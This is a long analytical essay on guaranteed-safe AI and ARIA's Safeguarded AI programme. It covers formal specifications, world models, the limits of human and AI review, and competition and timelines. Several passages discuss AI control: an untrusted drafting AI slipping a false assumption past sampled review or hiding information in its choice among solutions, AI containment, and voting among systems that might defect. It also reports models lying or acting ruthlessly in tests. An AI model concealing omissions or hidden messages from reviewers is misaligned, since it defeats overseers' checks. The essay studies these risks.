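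*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. Its system, CryptoProver, received top-level requirements for a library used in the messaging app Signal, along with a trusted collection of mathematical facts. It wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $467 in recorded model costs. People still have to review the top-level requirements and the trusted facts, but not the internal specifications, because a mistake in one of those either prevents the main proof from succeeding or leaves it valid.

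Translating informal mathematics into formal statements raises the same difficulty. Proving the translated statement doesn't show that the translation is faithful, since a weaker statement is usually easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest counting a formal theorem as a correct translation only if it is also useful for proving other results, as its informal counterpart is.

This is a good test of the sorting function, because a proof that a search of the sorted list finds every patient would fail if the specification allowed the function to return an empty list. Fonseca and colleagues tried something similar on IronFleet, combining its specification with one for a simple counter. They proved that a single request could leave the counter in any state, because the specification let the servers repeat it. But no further proof relies on the top-level specification, so this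 method can't test whether people chose the right one.

### Narrow rules and vague harms

Proponents reply that a safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification can be more conservative than human preferences by marking which states a system may enter in a particular setting. The battery must stay below 45 °C whether the van's owner prefers speed or long battery life. Engineers can specify performance separately.

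A rule about a whole system can also avoid concepts that are hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can formally define what it means for a self-driving car's camera software to recognise every object correctly. Engineers can still require that the car doesn't collide with anything.

The other part of the reply is accountability, because people can read an explicit rule and dispute it. A fire officer might demand a limit of 40 °C, and the engineers could then work out how much longer charging would take. The essay contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, but nobody knows exactly how each principle will affect its behaviour. Publishing a rule would help most with omissions, since one reader who knows about lithium deposits could repair the battery's rule, but it would help less with an omission that no reader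 knows enough to notice.

Critics answer that this works only where people already know which states are dangerous. The essay quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who wrote that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", because proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. This is a good objection to claims of completeness, since nobody can list in advance all the new ways a system might cause harm, but it does not rule out guarantees relative to a model, which proponents accept.

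Dalrymple and colleagues grant much of this. People disagree about borderline cases of "harm", and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on facts all over the world. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what the chatbot believes.

Developers often use something measurable in place of harm, and an AI system may learn to satisfy the measure without avoiding the harm. For example, a care robot that must prevent falls and never press on a person with more than a certain force could park itself against the bedroom door every night. This would prevent falls on the stairs by trapping the person in the bedroom. This is *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A simple robot would be unlikely to find such a plan, but a better planner would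 find more of them, so a specification that was adequate for one generation of AI could fail for the next.

Part of the answer is to use limits that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of safety specifications. This removes one source of pressure, but the robot's main task creates another, because blocking the door is an easy way to prevent falls.

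The essay concedes that guaranteed-safe AI isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Both sides also agree that people can write good rules for charging batteries, but they disagree about applications in between. The 2024 paper includes household robots among its examples and lists "ensuring no harm comes to humans" as part of the specification, even though it admits this is hard to formalise.

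### Learned concepts inside a formal rule

Suppose a robot must stop when a person is near. Developers could let a neural network decide what counts as a person, which is level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' specification ladder. Or they could use a definition that an AI system writes and people audit, which is level 5.

The robot's audited definition of a person might be any moving object whose surface is warmer than 25 °C. An auditor can quickly see that this includes cats and leaves out someone asleep under a blanket. A network trained on millions of images would probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody could list them. The verifier's proofs about the robot would hold only when the network identified people correctly.

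An AI planner could also exploit the network's errors. If the network fails to recognise people from some unusual angle, a planner optimising for speed might learn to approach them from that angle. If an audited definition had a similar gap, people could repair it as soon as they saw it exploited. They could retrain the network too, but they wouldn't know what else the retraining had changed.

Developers could also try to learn a whole specification from examples of human choices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that developers can't identify what people want from most such data, even with an unlimited supply. Drivers who always charge their vans at night may be protecting the batteries or saving money on electricity, and observing more nights of the same behaviour won't show which.

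Software agents need similar compromises. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes specifications for AI agents that express some conditions in ordinary language or through neural components. A formal rule might require an office assistant to ask before sending confidential documents outside the company, while a language model decides which documents are confidential. The verifier could usefully prove that the assistant always asks when the model flags a document, but it could not prove that the model flags every confidential document. Someone trying to steal one might word it to look harmless.

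When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, developers can combine the two methods. The robot could stop whenever either the network or the heat rule indicates a person, although it would then also stop for every cat. If each method missed one person in a thousand and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for redundant sensors in a self-driving car. But a thick blanket might hide a person from both methods, and the true miss rate would then be much higher.

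This combination relies on a crude but cautious rule for what counts as a person. For harmful advice, the only rule cautious enough might be to give no advice at all.

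## Can people check what AI drafts?

Someone who knows about lithium deposits can fix the battery's specification, but only after reading it. If AI systems write the world models, specifications and proofs, people's main remaining job is to read them. More computation speeds up the writing without making people read any faster.

### What free drafting saves

Suppose a world model takes 100 hours to produce by hand, 90 for writing and 10 for review. If an AI system does all the writing for nothing, the 10 hours of review remain, so the labour falls to a tenth at best. More generally, let $r$ be review's share of the original work, and suppose that an AI draft takes $k$ times as long to review as a hand-written one. Once drafting is free, the labour falls by a factor of

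$$\frac{1}{r\,k}$$

An AI draft may take longer to review because it has more lines, because each line is harder to follow, or because there is no colleague who wrote it and can explain it.

| AI draft compared with a hand-written one | Hours of review | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equally long and clear | 10 | 10 times |
| Twice as long | 20 | 5 times |
| Three times as long, and each line takes twice as long to read | 60 | 1.7 times |
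| Ten times as long | 100 | None |

Better models don't necessarily write drafts that are easier to check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested language models on writing specifications for C programs. The stronger models made fewer syntax errors, but they also wrote more complex specifications that the tests could not clearly classify as right or wrong. About 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's syntactically correct specifications could not be clearly classified.

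### What people still have to read

A trusted proof checker verifies the proofs, so people have to read only the specification and the assumptions in the world model. For the seL4 operating system kernel, that means reading a 4,900-line abstract specification instead of a 200,000-line proof. But the specification is about two-thirds as long as the verified code, and a kernel with twice as many operations would probably need a specification about twice as long.

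How much people have to read therefore depends mostly on what a system has to do and what can affect it, not on how it works inside. A sorting function has to meet the same two conditions whatever method it uses, but each new drug or machine in a hospital adds assumptions that somebody has to check.

Dalrymple expects the assumptions to stay short enough even for very large problems. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he argues that the best engineering designs are enormously complicated but the best scientific theories are simple. A superintelligent AI might therefore write a proof that no one could follow, based on scientific assumptions that people could just about understand. The proof could even include neural networks, such as one that approximates a solution to the equations for air flow. It would show how large the network's error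 could be, so people would have to read the equations but not the network.

This is a good argument about the laws of physics, which are the same in every hospital. It is weaker for everything else in a hospital's world model, such as which drugs the pharmacy stocks and what nurses do when an alarm keeps going off, because those facts can't be derived from a short theory.

Even for the science, Dalrymple thinks many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists would have to audit the models, with help from AI. He doesn't say for how long. If each spent a year on it, the audit would take several thousand to several hundred thousand person-years, compared with about 2,000 for Cyc. Many projects could share the result, but the audit would still take more human labour than Cyc did, even after AI had done the drafting.

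### A company whose reviewers fell behind

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can easily review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. They took ten months to do it, and by then the company attributed about 90 per cent of the changes to AI.

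The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

In the time it took to make 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 changes were made without human review. Over the same length of time in April 2026, about 99 were, a ninefold increase. The number of changes on which a reviewer commented rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing, but the total number of changes grew much faster. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

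AI-written changes also had about 56 per cent more lines than others by the same author in the same month. If reading time grew in proportion to length, this would reduce the tenfold gain to about 6.4-fold. After allowing for size, AI-written changes still took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of correction, so the delay was probably not due to worse code. The 20 per cent figure is for elapsed time, which includes waiting.

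The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise after review became thinner. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have done a good job. But the measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues treat it only as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. The study also covers only one company, which was keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

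A company can often accept less thorough review of ordinary software, because tests and users find many of the remaining mistakes. But a false assumption about a rare flood might cause no trouble for years, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the reviewers had caught it.

### People reading formal rules

Guaranteed-safe AI relies on experts being able to tell a good formal model or specification from a bad one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested something close to this. They showed 62 adults starting positions from a simple game of capture the flag, in which blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red ones. Each position came with formal rules that limited what the blue robots could do. Participants had to decide whether *every* plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all.

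The auditor of a safety specification must also judge whether everything the rules permit is acceptable. Participants in the experiment answered correctly 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants erred more often towards approval: they were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods scored higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. The rules had only 17 to 49 symbols each.

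The experiment probably underestimates professional auditors. The participants had only just learned the game, they had no software to help them, and only 13 of them were familiar with formal methods. The engineers auditing the battery charger would know about batteries and could take weeks. But the tendency to approve seems to persist with training. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew a similar formal language. Siu and colleagues reanalysed its data and found higher scores but a similar pattern of mistakes.

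They also looked for earlier evidence that people can use such rules to check a system. Of 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. A full audit moves a world model up a level on Dalrymple and colleagues' ladder, but having experts read a draft doesn't make it safer if they tend to approve whatever they read.

An AI system's fluent explanation might make that tendency worse. Siu and colleagues' experiment involved no AI, so it did not test this. AI systems have a related problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* gave language models incorrect programs and asked for specifications that matched the original requirements. When a specification wrongly accepted a faulty program, the model had more often copied the program's mistake than written a specification that was too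 weak. A reviewer, human or AI, might therefore do better to write down what the rule should be before looking at the draft.

### Reviewing in parts

Reviewers can read less if a large model is built from smaller ones, each with a stated guarantee about its behaviour. To check one part, they then need to read only that part and the guarantees of its neighbours. ARIA's theory projects are meant to make this possible for models of different kinds.

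Suppose a depot charges many vans indoors. In the battery model, a battery is guaranteed to stay below 45 °C if the air stays below 38 °C. In a separate building model, the air is guaranteed to stay below 38 °C if the equipment inside gives off no more than 5 kilowatts of heat. Battery experts can review the first model and heating engineers the second. If each charger gives off 0.4 kilowatts, a computer can confirm that the batteries will stay below 45 °C with 12 vans charging (4.8 kilowatts), but not with 13 (5.2 kilowatts). Combining guarantees in this way is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

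Reviewing a model part by part saves the most time when something changes. If a model has 100 parts and each takes 20 hours to review, the first audit takes 2,000 hours. Replacing one part later requires only 20 more hours of review, provided that the new part has the same guarantees as the old one.

But the computer can only compare promises that somebody has written down. If neither model includes the heat from the chargers, both can pass review, and the depot can still overheat when 13 vans charge at once. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs. If people spent one hour on each pair looking for unlisted effects, they would need more than twice as long as they needed for the parts. Dividing up a model therefore works best where the parts really are separate, as programs are when seL4 isolates them.

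### Tools that direct attention

Safeguarded AI also funds tools for writing and auditing formal models. Ammann wants them to let people move between ordinary language, formulas and diagrams, and to show reviewers the hidden assumptions and unusual cases that most need their attention. The programme's thesis lists CatColab, the Topos Institute's software for building formal models collaboratively, among the work behind these plans. The programme's planned database would record where each choice came from, along with any abandoned attempts. When two edits conflicted, it would show which constraint they broke instead of just listing the lines that differed.

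An earlier version of the programme's website described AI assistants that would show reviewers sample trajectories, or examples of what the system might do under the current rules. Siu and colleagues recommend something similar, because an example may be easier to judge than a rule. An engineer could fail to notice that a list of formulas lacks the rule about cold batteries, but would probably object to a picture of a frozen van charging at full current. ARIA's thesis sets goals for these tools but gives no measurements of how much time they save or how many mistakes they catch.

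A similar tool for ordinary code has produced results. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which translates AI-written Python into structured English. Fixed rules do most of the translating, because a language model's summary might leave out the detail that is wrong. A language model then compares the English with the user's request, highlights suspicious lines and asks a specific question about each. After the user answers, software checks the corrected program against the properties the user approved.

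With this help, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 29–73 per cent, depending on the model and task, to 65–94 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also studied about 200 bugs from each of two models and found that more than 80 per cent were visible in the English version. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough to see the bug. But the programmers who judged whether a bug was visible had also seen the failed tests and error messages, which make a mistake much easier to spot.

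The comparison with Siu's experiment suggests that translation into English isn't enough by itself, and that the highlighted lines and questions may account for much of the benefit. At least 6 per cent of the programs still failed, so this is far from a guarantee.

### AI reviewers

AI systems can do some of the reviewing too. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found that language models were good at flagging faulty specifications for people to examine but not reliable enough to make the final decision.

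Suppose a world model has 1,000 assumptions, of which 20 are false, and an AI reviewer flags 200, including 18 of the false ones. Experts who read only those 200 do a fifth of the work, but they never see the other two false assumptions. Either of those could be enough to make a guarantee worthless, even though catching 18 of 20 would be an excellent result for most software.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they all miss the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for two humans and about 5 per cent for a human and an AI. Most criticisms that only the AI made were correct. An AI reviewer was therefore a useful addition to a human panel, but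 a second and third AI added less variety.

Adding reviewers helps less when they share blind spots, whether they are checking scientific papers or formal models. If three reviewers each miss one in five false assumptions, and their misses are independent, only one in 125 gets past all three. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about one in ten gets past them, and adding a hundred similar reviewers would hardly reduce that.

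Looking for counterexamples is a better use of AI reviewers, because people can check a counterexample without trusting whoever found it. But someone still has to decide whether the case is acceptable, which is why *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) concludes that nobody can fully automate specification validation.

Monitoring after deployment can catch some mistakes that reviewers miss, if those mistakes show up in the sensor readings before they do serious harm. It also gives people more to check. If a company runs 10,000 vans and each has one false alarm a year, engineers have about 27 false alarms to investigate every day. They might then make the monitor less sensitive, which would let more real errors through.

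### Drafts from an AI system that nobody trusts

Mistakes in a draft may be accidental, but an AI system with aims of its own might also leave something out on purpose, and checking a sample would then give much less protection. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen assumptions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the assumptions are false. In a model with 100,000 assumptions, there could still be nearly 1,000 false ones. If the AI deliberately included just one false assumption, the chance that the reviewers read it is only 0.3 per cent.

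The proponents' answer is Ammann's suggestion that an untrusted AI system should have to prove that its solution is the only acceptable one. If 1,024 charging schedules were acceptable, the choice among them could carry

$$\log_2 1024 = 10 \text{ bits}$$

of hidden information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that where a proof of uniqueness is too difficult, people could settle for a limit on this number.

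In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Dalrymple describes how to write a task with only one acceptable answer. People rank perhaps 50 criteria, and each one breaks the ties left by those above it. For the battery, the AI system might have to find the fastest safe schedule, breaking ties first by the lowest peak temperature and then by the smallest changes in current. It would also have to prove that no other schedule ranks as high. Most of the criteria would be there only to break ties and would need less careful review than the safety rules, because a badly chosen tiebreaker can lead to a worse schedule but not to one that breaks those rules.

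Dalrymple guesses, without giving a calculation, that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. That is a large amount of work but, as he says, far less than unrestricted AI could do.

This is a good answer for the last step, in which an AI system solves a problem that people have already stated. It doesn't help with the first step, because a hospital has no single correct world model. The drafting system has to choose what to include, how to divide it up and which details to leave out, and any of these choices could introduce a mistake or a deliberate omission. Dalrymple accepts a related limit and would use his method only where people can reliably audit the specification.

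ARIA recognises the difficulty. Its programme assumes that nobody has to trust the AI agents blindly, but Ammann writes that the amount of help they can give still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA therefore keeps checking whether alignment methods still work as models improve, and whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

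The reply to the critics is thus partly circular, though much more so for world models than for proofs. If experts check every assumption in a world model themselves, they don't have to trust the drafter, but the gain in labour is limited to about tenfold in the first example and is smaller if the draft is long. If they read only what an AI reviewer flags, they can handle much larger models, but the guarantee then depends on the AI systems that drafted and screened those models.

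The AI that drafts a world model could be weaker and better tested than the AI that the world model is meant to contain, so the process isn't entirely circular. People might reasonably trust an older language model to describe a power grid before they trusted a much more capable one to run it. But the weaker system would have to be good enough at modelling, and ARIA has dropped its plan to train specialised systems for this.

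Dalrymple's expectations have changed in the same direction. He originally planned to get useful work out of AI systems that nobody could trust. He now expects many AI systems to be well aligned, and sees the tools as a way for them to prove things to one another and defend against the ones that aren't. Formal proofs would still be valuable for that, but the plan would then depend on someone first making most of those systems trustworthy by other means.

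## Where guarantees would be useful, and whether they would come in time

Even if experts managed to audit everything the AI systems draft, critics would object that guaranteed systems cover too little of what people want from AI, that customers will prefer unrestricted AI, or that the guarantees will arrive too late.

### Claimed and disclaimed domains

Ammann lists 39 applications that she would like Safeguarded AI's tools to reach eventually, from encryption to vaccine supply chains. Proponents have also named areas where they expect the approach to work badly. The table adds what a world model would have to cover in each case.

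| Application | Proponents' position | What the world model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems, encryption and other software | Claimed, and the current focus | What the code does on a given processor |
| Processors and other hardware | Claimed | The circuits, and faults or tampering in the actual machine |
| Power grids | Claimed for later | Equipment, weather and total demand |
| Supply chains | Claimed for later | Stocks, transport, and how suppliers and customers behave |
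| Clinical trials | Claimed for later | How patients respond, unless the guarantee concerns only the statistics |
| Chatbots | Disclaimed | Anything a user might do with an answer |
| Tasks that turn on one person's choices | Less suitable | What that person will do |

Within a single domain, some guarantees are much easier to give than others. For example, people might require an AI system that designs clinical trials to guarantee that a useless drug has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This doesn't take a model of the human body, because if researchers randomly assign patients to a useless drug or a placebo, only chance can make the two groups' results differ, and statisticians can calculate how often chance would produce a large enough difference. Requiring this guarantee could also catch a common mistake. If researchers check the results five times during the trial and stop as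 soon as the drug seems to work, a useless drug's chance of passing rises to about 14 per cent. But a guarantee that the drug won't harm anyone would need the kind of biological model that Dickson thinks is out of reach.

Ammann's list also includes robots that work around people, hospital triage, and weather prediction. These fit badly with her earlier statement that the approach suits domains without chaotic dynamics and is less suited to problems that depend on individuals. She may have narrow guarantees in mind. For instance, a proof could show that a robot's arm will never press on someone with more than a set force, without showing that the robot will never startle an old man into falling.

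Many narrow applications could still have a broad effect together. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the workflow can be general even if each product is narrow, because people can reuse it in one domain after another. But in their 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz told Dalrymple that he had never understood how accumulating small proofs would make society as a whole safe.

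Dalrymple answered with the example of a factory that makes protective masks for a pandemic. The verifier only has to show that the factory's robots make masks and can't make drones, not that a particular genetic sequence is harmless. This is far easier to specify than "do no harm", though it still requires a physical model of what the robots could build. The factory would help against a dangerous AI system elsewhere only by leaving people better protected against one kind of attack.

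### Five to twelve per cent of GDP

A commenter on Ammann's 2025 essay asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could prove that its answer was correct and unique. The closest answer is Dalrymple's guess, in the same interview, of 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. When Labenz asked him what would be technically possible, leaving politics aside, Dalrymple described a superintelligent AI that nobody could talk to, confined in a secure container and given only problems with a single best solution. He thought such containers could hold for another 20 or 30 years, until the AI might discover new physics.

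In an economy of £3 trillion a year, about the size of Britain's, his range is £150 billion to £360 billion. He didn't say which industries he had in mind.

The figure could be too low for guaranteed-safe AI in general. If people trusted the AI system not to hide messages in its choice of solution, they could also use it for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as most battery charging. The figure could also be too high, because it assumes that people have already written the specifications and the scientific models behind them, which they have done for very little of the economy.

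GDP is also a poor measure of how much a guarantee would contribute to safety. Masks, for example, are a tiny part of the economy in most years but matter a great deal in a pandemic. The figure is still discouraging for competition between AI systems. If it is roughly right, a country that limited its most powerful AI to such tasks would give up its help with about nine-tenths of the country's present economic activity.

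### What starting with software implies

Ammann argues for verified software because AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders. A proof rules out a whole class of bugs, so it could end the contest over them instead of speeding it up. Dalrymple considers cyberattack the one kind of attack that people can fundamentally defend against. In November 2025 he told ARIA that his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once made over dedicated wires and now make over the open internet.

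A firewall like this would be valuable because it would stop an attacker's messages from reaching a grid's control room. But it would not check the orders that the grid's own AI controller gives to power stations, as the gatekeeper in the original plan would. The operators have put that controller inside the firewall, so with the firewall alone it could still cause a blackout.

Verified software could also help to build the container for a dangerous AI system. Dalrymple calls this the easy part. AI companies already have a commercial reason to improve their security, because they want to keep spies out. He says, though, that current technology can't reach the highest level on the security scale published by RAND, an American research institute. He thinks the hard part is getting useful work out of an AI system that people can't safely talk to, which for physical tasks requires a world model.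 The cybersecurity projects could therefore succeed completely without testing the main difficulty of the original plan.

### Competing with unrestricted AI

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to using AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He expects this approach to be uncompetitive, because explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He is happy for people to use explicit software where it works better, but AI systems will still do the remaining work, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those systems.

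The general definition of guaranteed-safe AI avoids part of this objection because it allows the controller to be a neural network of any size. The objection applies more strongly to Safeguarded AI. As Dalrymple now describes it, the powerful AI stays in its container and people take out only the software it makes, which may include small neural networks that each do one job. Such software is enough for charging a battery, but a household robot that has to understand spoken requests would probably need a much larger network, and customers would notice if it didn't have one.

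Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that AI tools, which only answer questions, are unstable as a safety measure. Somebody will ask the tool which action would be best, have a program carry out the answer, and ask again. That loop takes only a few lines of code, and it turns the tool into an agent.

Omohundro replied that people can give any problem they want solved to an AI system that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs. Even if the system ran in a loop all day, a gatekeeper would check every action before it took effect. This works only if whoever runs the system wants a gatekeeper, because anyone with a copy can leave it out. Omohundro admitted that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. He feared that models small enough to run on a phone might soon do harm, and concluded that society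 needs infrastructure that such models can't subvert. That conclusion is close to ARIA's present focus on protecting the targets.

On cost, proponents answer that a world model can serve many AI systems. Suppose a power grid's model costs £50 million to build and audit, and verifying one controller against it costs £1 million. If $n$ controllers share the model, each costs

$$\frac{50}{n} + 1 \ \text{million pounds}$$

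The cost is £51 million for a single controller but £3.5 million each for twenty. The twenty might come from several companies over several years. The saving is smaller if the grid changes so often that experts have to keep re-auditing the model.

Proponents have their best answer in regulated industries. Ammann points out that organisations already forgo useful AI because they don't trust it. If a grid operator isn't allowed to hand control to an unverified AI system, a guaranteed one only has to beat the operator's current staff and software, even if the unverified system would do better still.

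The regulator would also need to know that the proof describes the machine in use, which Dickson considered a serious obstacle. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptographic authentication to tie each certificate to its system, but this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Evidence that customers will adopt such systems comes mostly from software. Labenz mentioned Amazon, where, as he understands it, a proof shows that one cloud customer can't break out of its container and interfere with another's. A cloud company has good reason to pay for that proof, since it could lose many customers after a single escape. Ammann's essay lists present or near-future uses in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, but gives no example of a powerful AI system running a physical process under an audited world model. The history of the seL4 kernel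 is less encouraging, since most software buyers have never demanded that level of assurance. Unless the law requires guarantees or failures are very expensive, Hatfield-Dodds is probably right that the unrestricted system will outcompete the restricted one.

### Whether help with modelling needs superintelligence

Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with formal guarantees against serious threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all, and that this would be too late. He granted that AI was likely to help with proofs, but had doubts about modelling and specification. He pointed out that human experts had already spent something like millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, and were still far from the models that guaranteed-safe AI would need. He took artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI as good as a human expert at any task, and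 saw no reason to think that several orders of magnitude more workers of that quality would produce such models soon.

By late 2026, AI systems had gone well beyond the help with proofs that Dickson expected, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed. They can now also do long software tasks alone. Ammann cites MirrorCode, a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The model had an existing program to imitate, and the test measured writing code, not proving it correct. But CryptoProver's work on the Signal library included internal specifications as well as proofs. Cyberattacks are a serious threat, so Dickson's claim looks too strong for software.

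Physical modelling has advanced much less. Language models have written good world models of small games, but there is no comparable result for a power grid or a hospital. Dalrymple said in 2026 that the programme's work on world modelling was still nearly all theory, with nothing anyone could try out. He expected a mathematical treatise of several hundred pages in September and useful tools for supply chains, aircraft, drug manufacturing and power grids at the end of 2027. He considers this on schedule. Dickson's prediction has so far held up for physical modelling.

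His reasoning is weaker than his prediction. A million AI workers could put in five million hours of expert work in an afternoon. If modelling is slow because experts have too little time to think, that would speed it up enormously, even if no single worker were superintelligent. But some modelling is slow because physical work and measurement take time. Google's brain map required people to slice and scan tissue, and the engineers with the water tank would still need three weeks of readings, however many AI systems helped them. AI should therefore speed up modelling most where scientists already have the data and the theory but nobody has had time to write them down formally.

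Dickson's two stages, expert-level AI followed by superintelligence, also don't match what has happened. The same generation of AI systems can settle questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for decades, but hasn't shown that it can write a sound model of a hospital ward. Ammann argued in 2025 that AI able to do formal work could arrive without an uncontrollable surge in capabilities, and so far this has been right for proofs.

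Whether the help comes too late depends on what people want it for. In 2022 Dalrymple forecast that his plan would take 5 to 10 years, so it would be ready between 2027 and 2032. He recalls that Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, thought 30 to 60 years more likely. Dalrymple now calls even his own dates too late for the original purpose, which was to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He says the method would have had to be ready already for that. So he agrees with Dickson about the timing, but his reason is not that the research fell behind. The tools would also be only a beginning, because after 2027 a grid operator would still have to build a model of its own grid, have experts audit it and satisfy a regulator.

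### What Dalrymple changed his mind about

From 2022 to 2025, Dalrymple worked on the assumption that countries would agree to make everyone with enough computing power use AI safely, by his method or an equivalent one. He no longer thinks that is politically feasible. He cites a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a huge Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He argues that even if the project fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down.

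He adds that some governments and companies would now prefer a race even if everyone else were willing to stop. An example with invented numbers shows how this could be. Suppose a government values an agreed slowdown at 100. It values a race at 120 if things go well and at 0 if they end in catastrophe, which it thinks has probability $p$. It prefers to race when

$$120\,(1-p) > 100$$

or when $p$ is below about 17 per cent. If it believed the risk was 50 per cent, the race would be worth only 60 and it would rather slow down. Dalrymple thinks that coordination would be easy if everyone believed in a risk that high, but that perceived risk has fallen since about 2024. He allows that a frightening incident could reverse this.

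ARIA's milder judgement is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This weakens one of Ammann's own arguments from 2025, that proofs could help rivals to cooperate. For example, a country could prove that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit on computing without revealing what it had computed. But such a proof could replace trust only between countries that already want an agreement.

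Dalrymple still thinks an agreement on misuse is possible. The United States and China could agree to restrict models as capable as Anthropic's Fable to vetted organisations, because each could still compete in military and economic uses. That would keep the most capable models away from many criminals without requiring anyone to prove what the models do.

He has also become much more hopeful about AI systems themselves. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue about his views, describes him as hopeful about working with AI systems because some are already aligned enough. He told Labenz that he had questioned each new generation of language models to see whether it was becoming wise. He decided that none was, up to OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, changed his mind. He thought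 Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps backwards and Fable 5 was a recovery.

Dalrymple also relies on experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then praised Hitler. He thinks this suggests that a model's good and bad traits are linked, so training it in one virtue should improve the others. He expects companies to do this because misaligned products don't sell. Other people can repeat the experiments, but he admits that he gives them less weight than his own impressions, which nobody else can check.

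In *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, a written debate between Gabriel Alfour and Dalrymple (under his online name, davidad), Alfour asked about present-day AI agents whose only added ability was to talk nine out of ten people into almost anything within five minutes. Dalrymple put the chance that this would give the agents a decisive strategic advantage at 20 to 60 per cent, and thought such agents would be good to have. Safeguarded AI began from the opposite attitude, which he compares to handling uranium.

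He is still worried, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026) quotes his warning that AI could outcompete people in everything they need to keep control of their civilisation. He also expects some AI systems to go rogue, and is counting on a larger number of good ones to hold them off.

Labenz suggested that within two years an AI system might do three months' work from one request, with perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of actively working against its user. Dalrymple agreed but thought that groups of AI systems could contain the problem. If 20 systems vote on each decision, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on a given day, the chance that at least 11 defect that day is less than one in $10^{27}$.

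That holds only if they defect independently. If a flaw in their shared training made all 20 defect together on one day in 10,000, a single group would fail about once in 27 years, but one of a thousand such groups would fail about every ten days if their bad days were unrelated. Dalrymple gives an example of such a flaw. He believes Claude behaves ruthlessly in simulated businesses because Anthropic's training taught it that breaking rules is acceptable in tests, which would affect every copy. He recommends giving the systems different instructions, which he thinks is probably enough, and preferably using models from different companies.

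Nobody has measured how often such groups would fail together, so his new plan replaces an assumption about governments with an untested one about AI systems. If current models are less trustworthy than he believes, people will need the contained and verified AI that he set out to build in 2022, but its world-modelling tools are still not due until the end of 2027.
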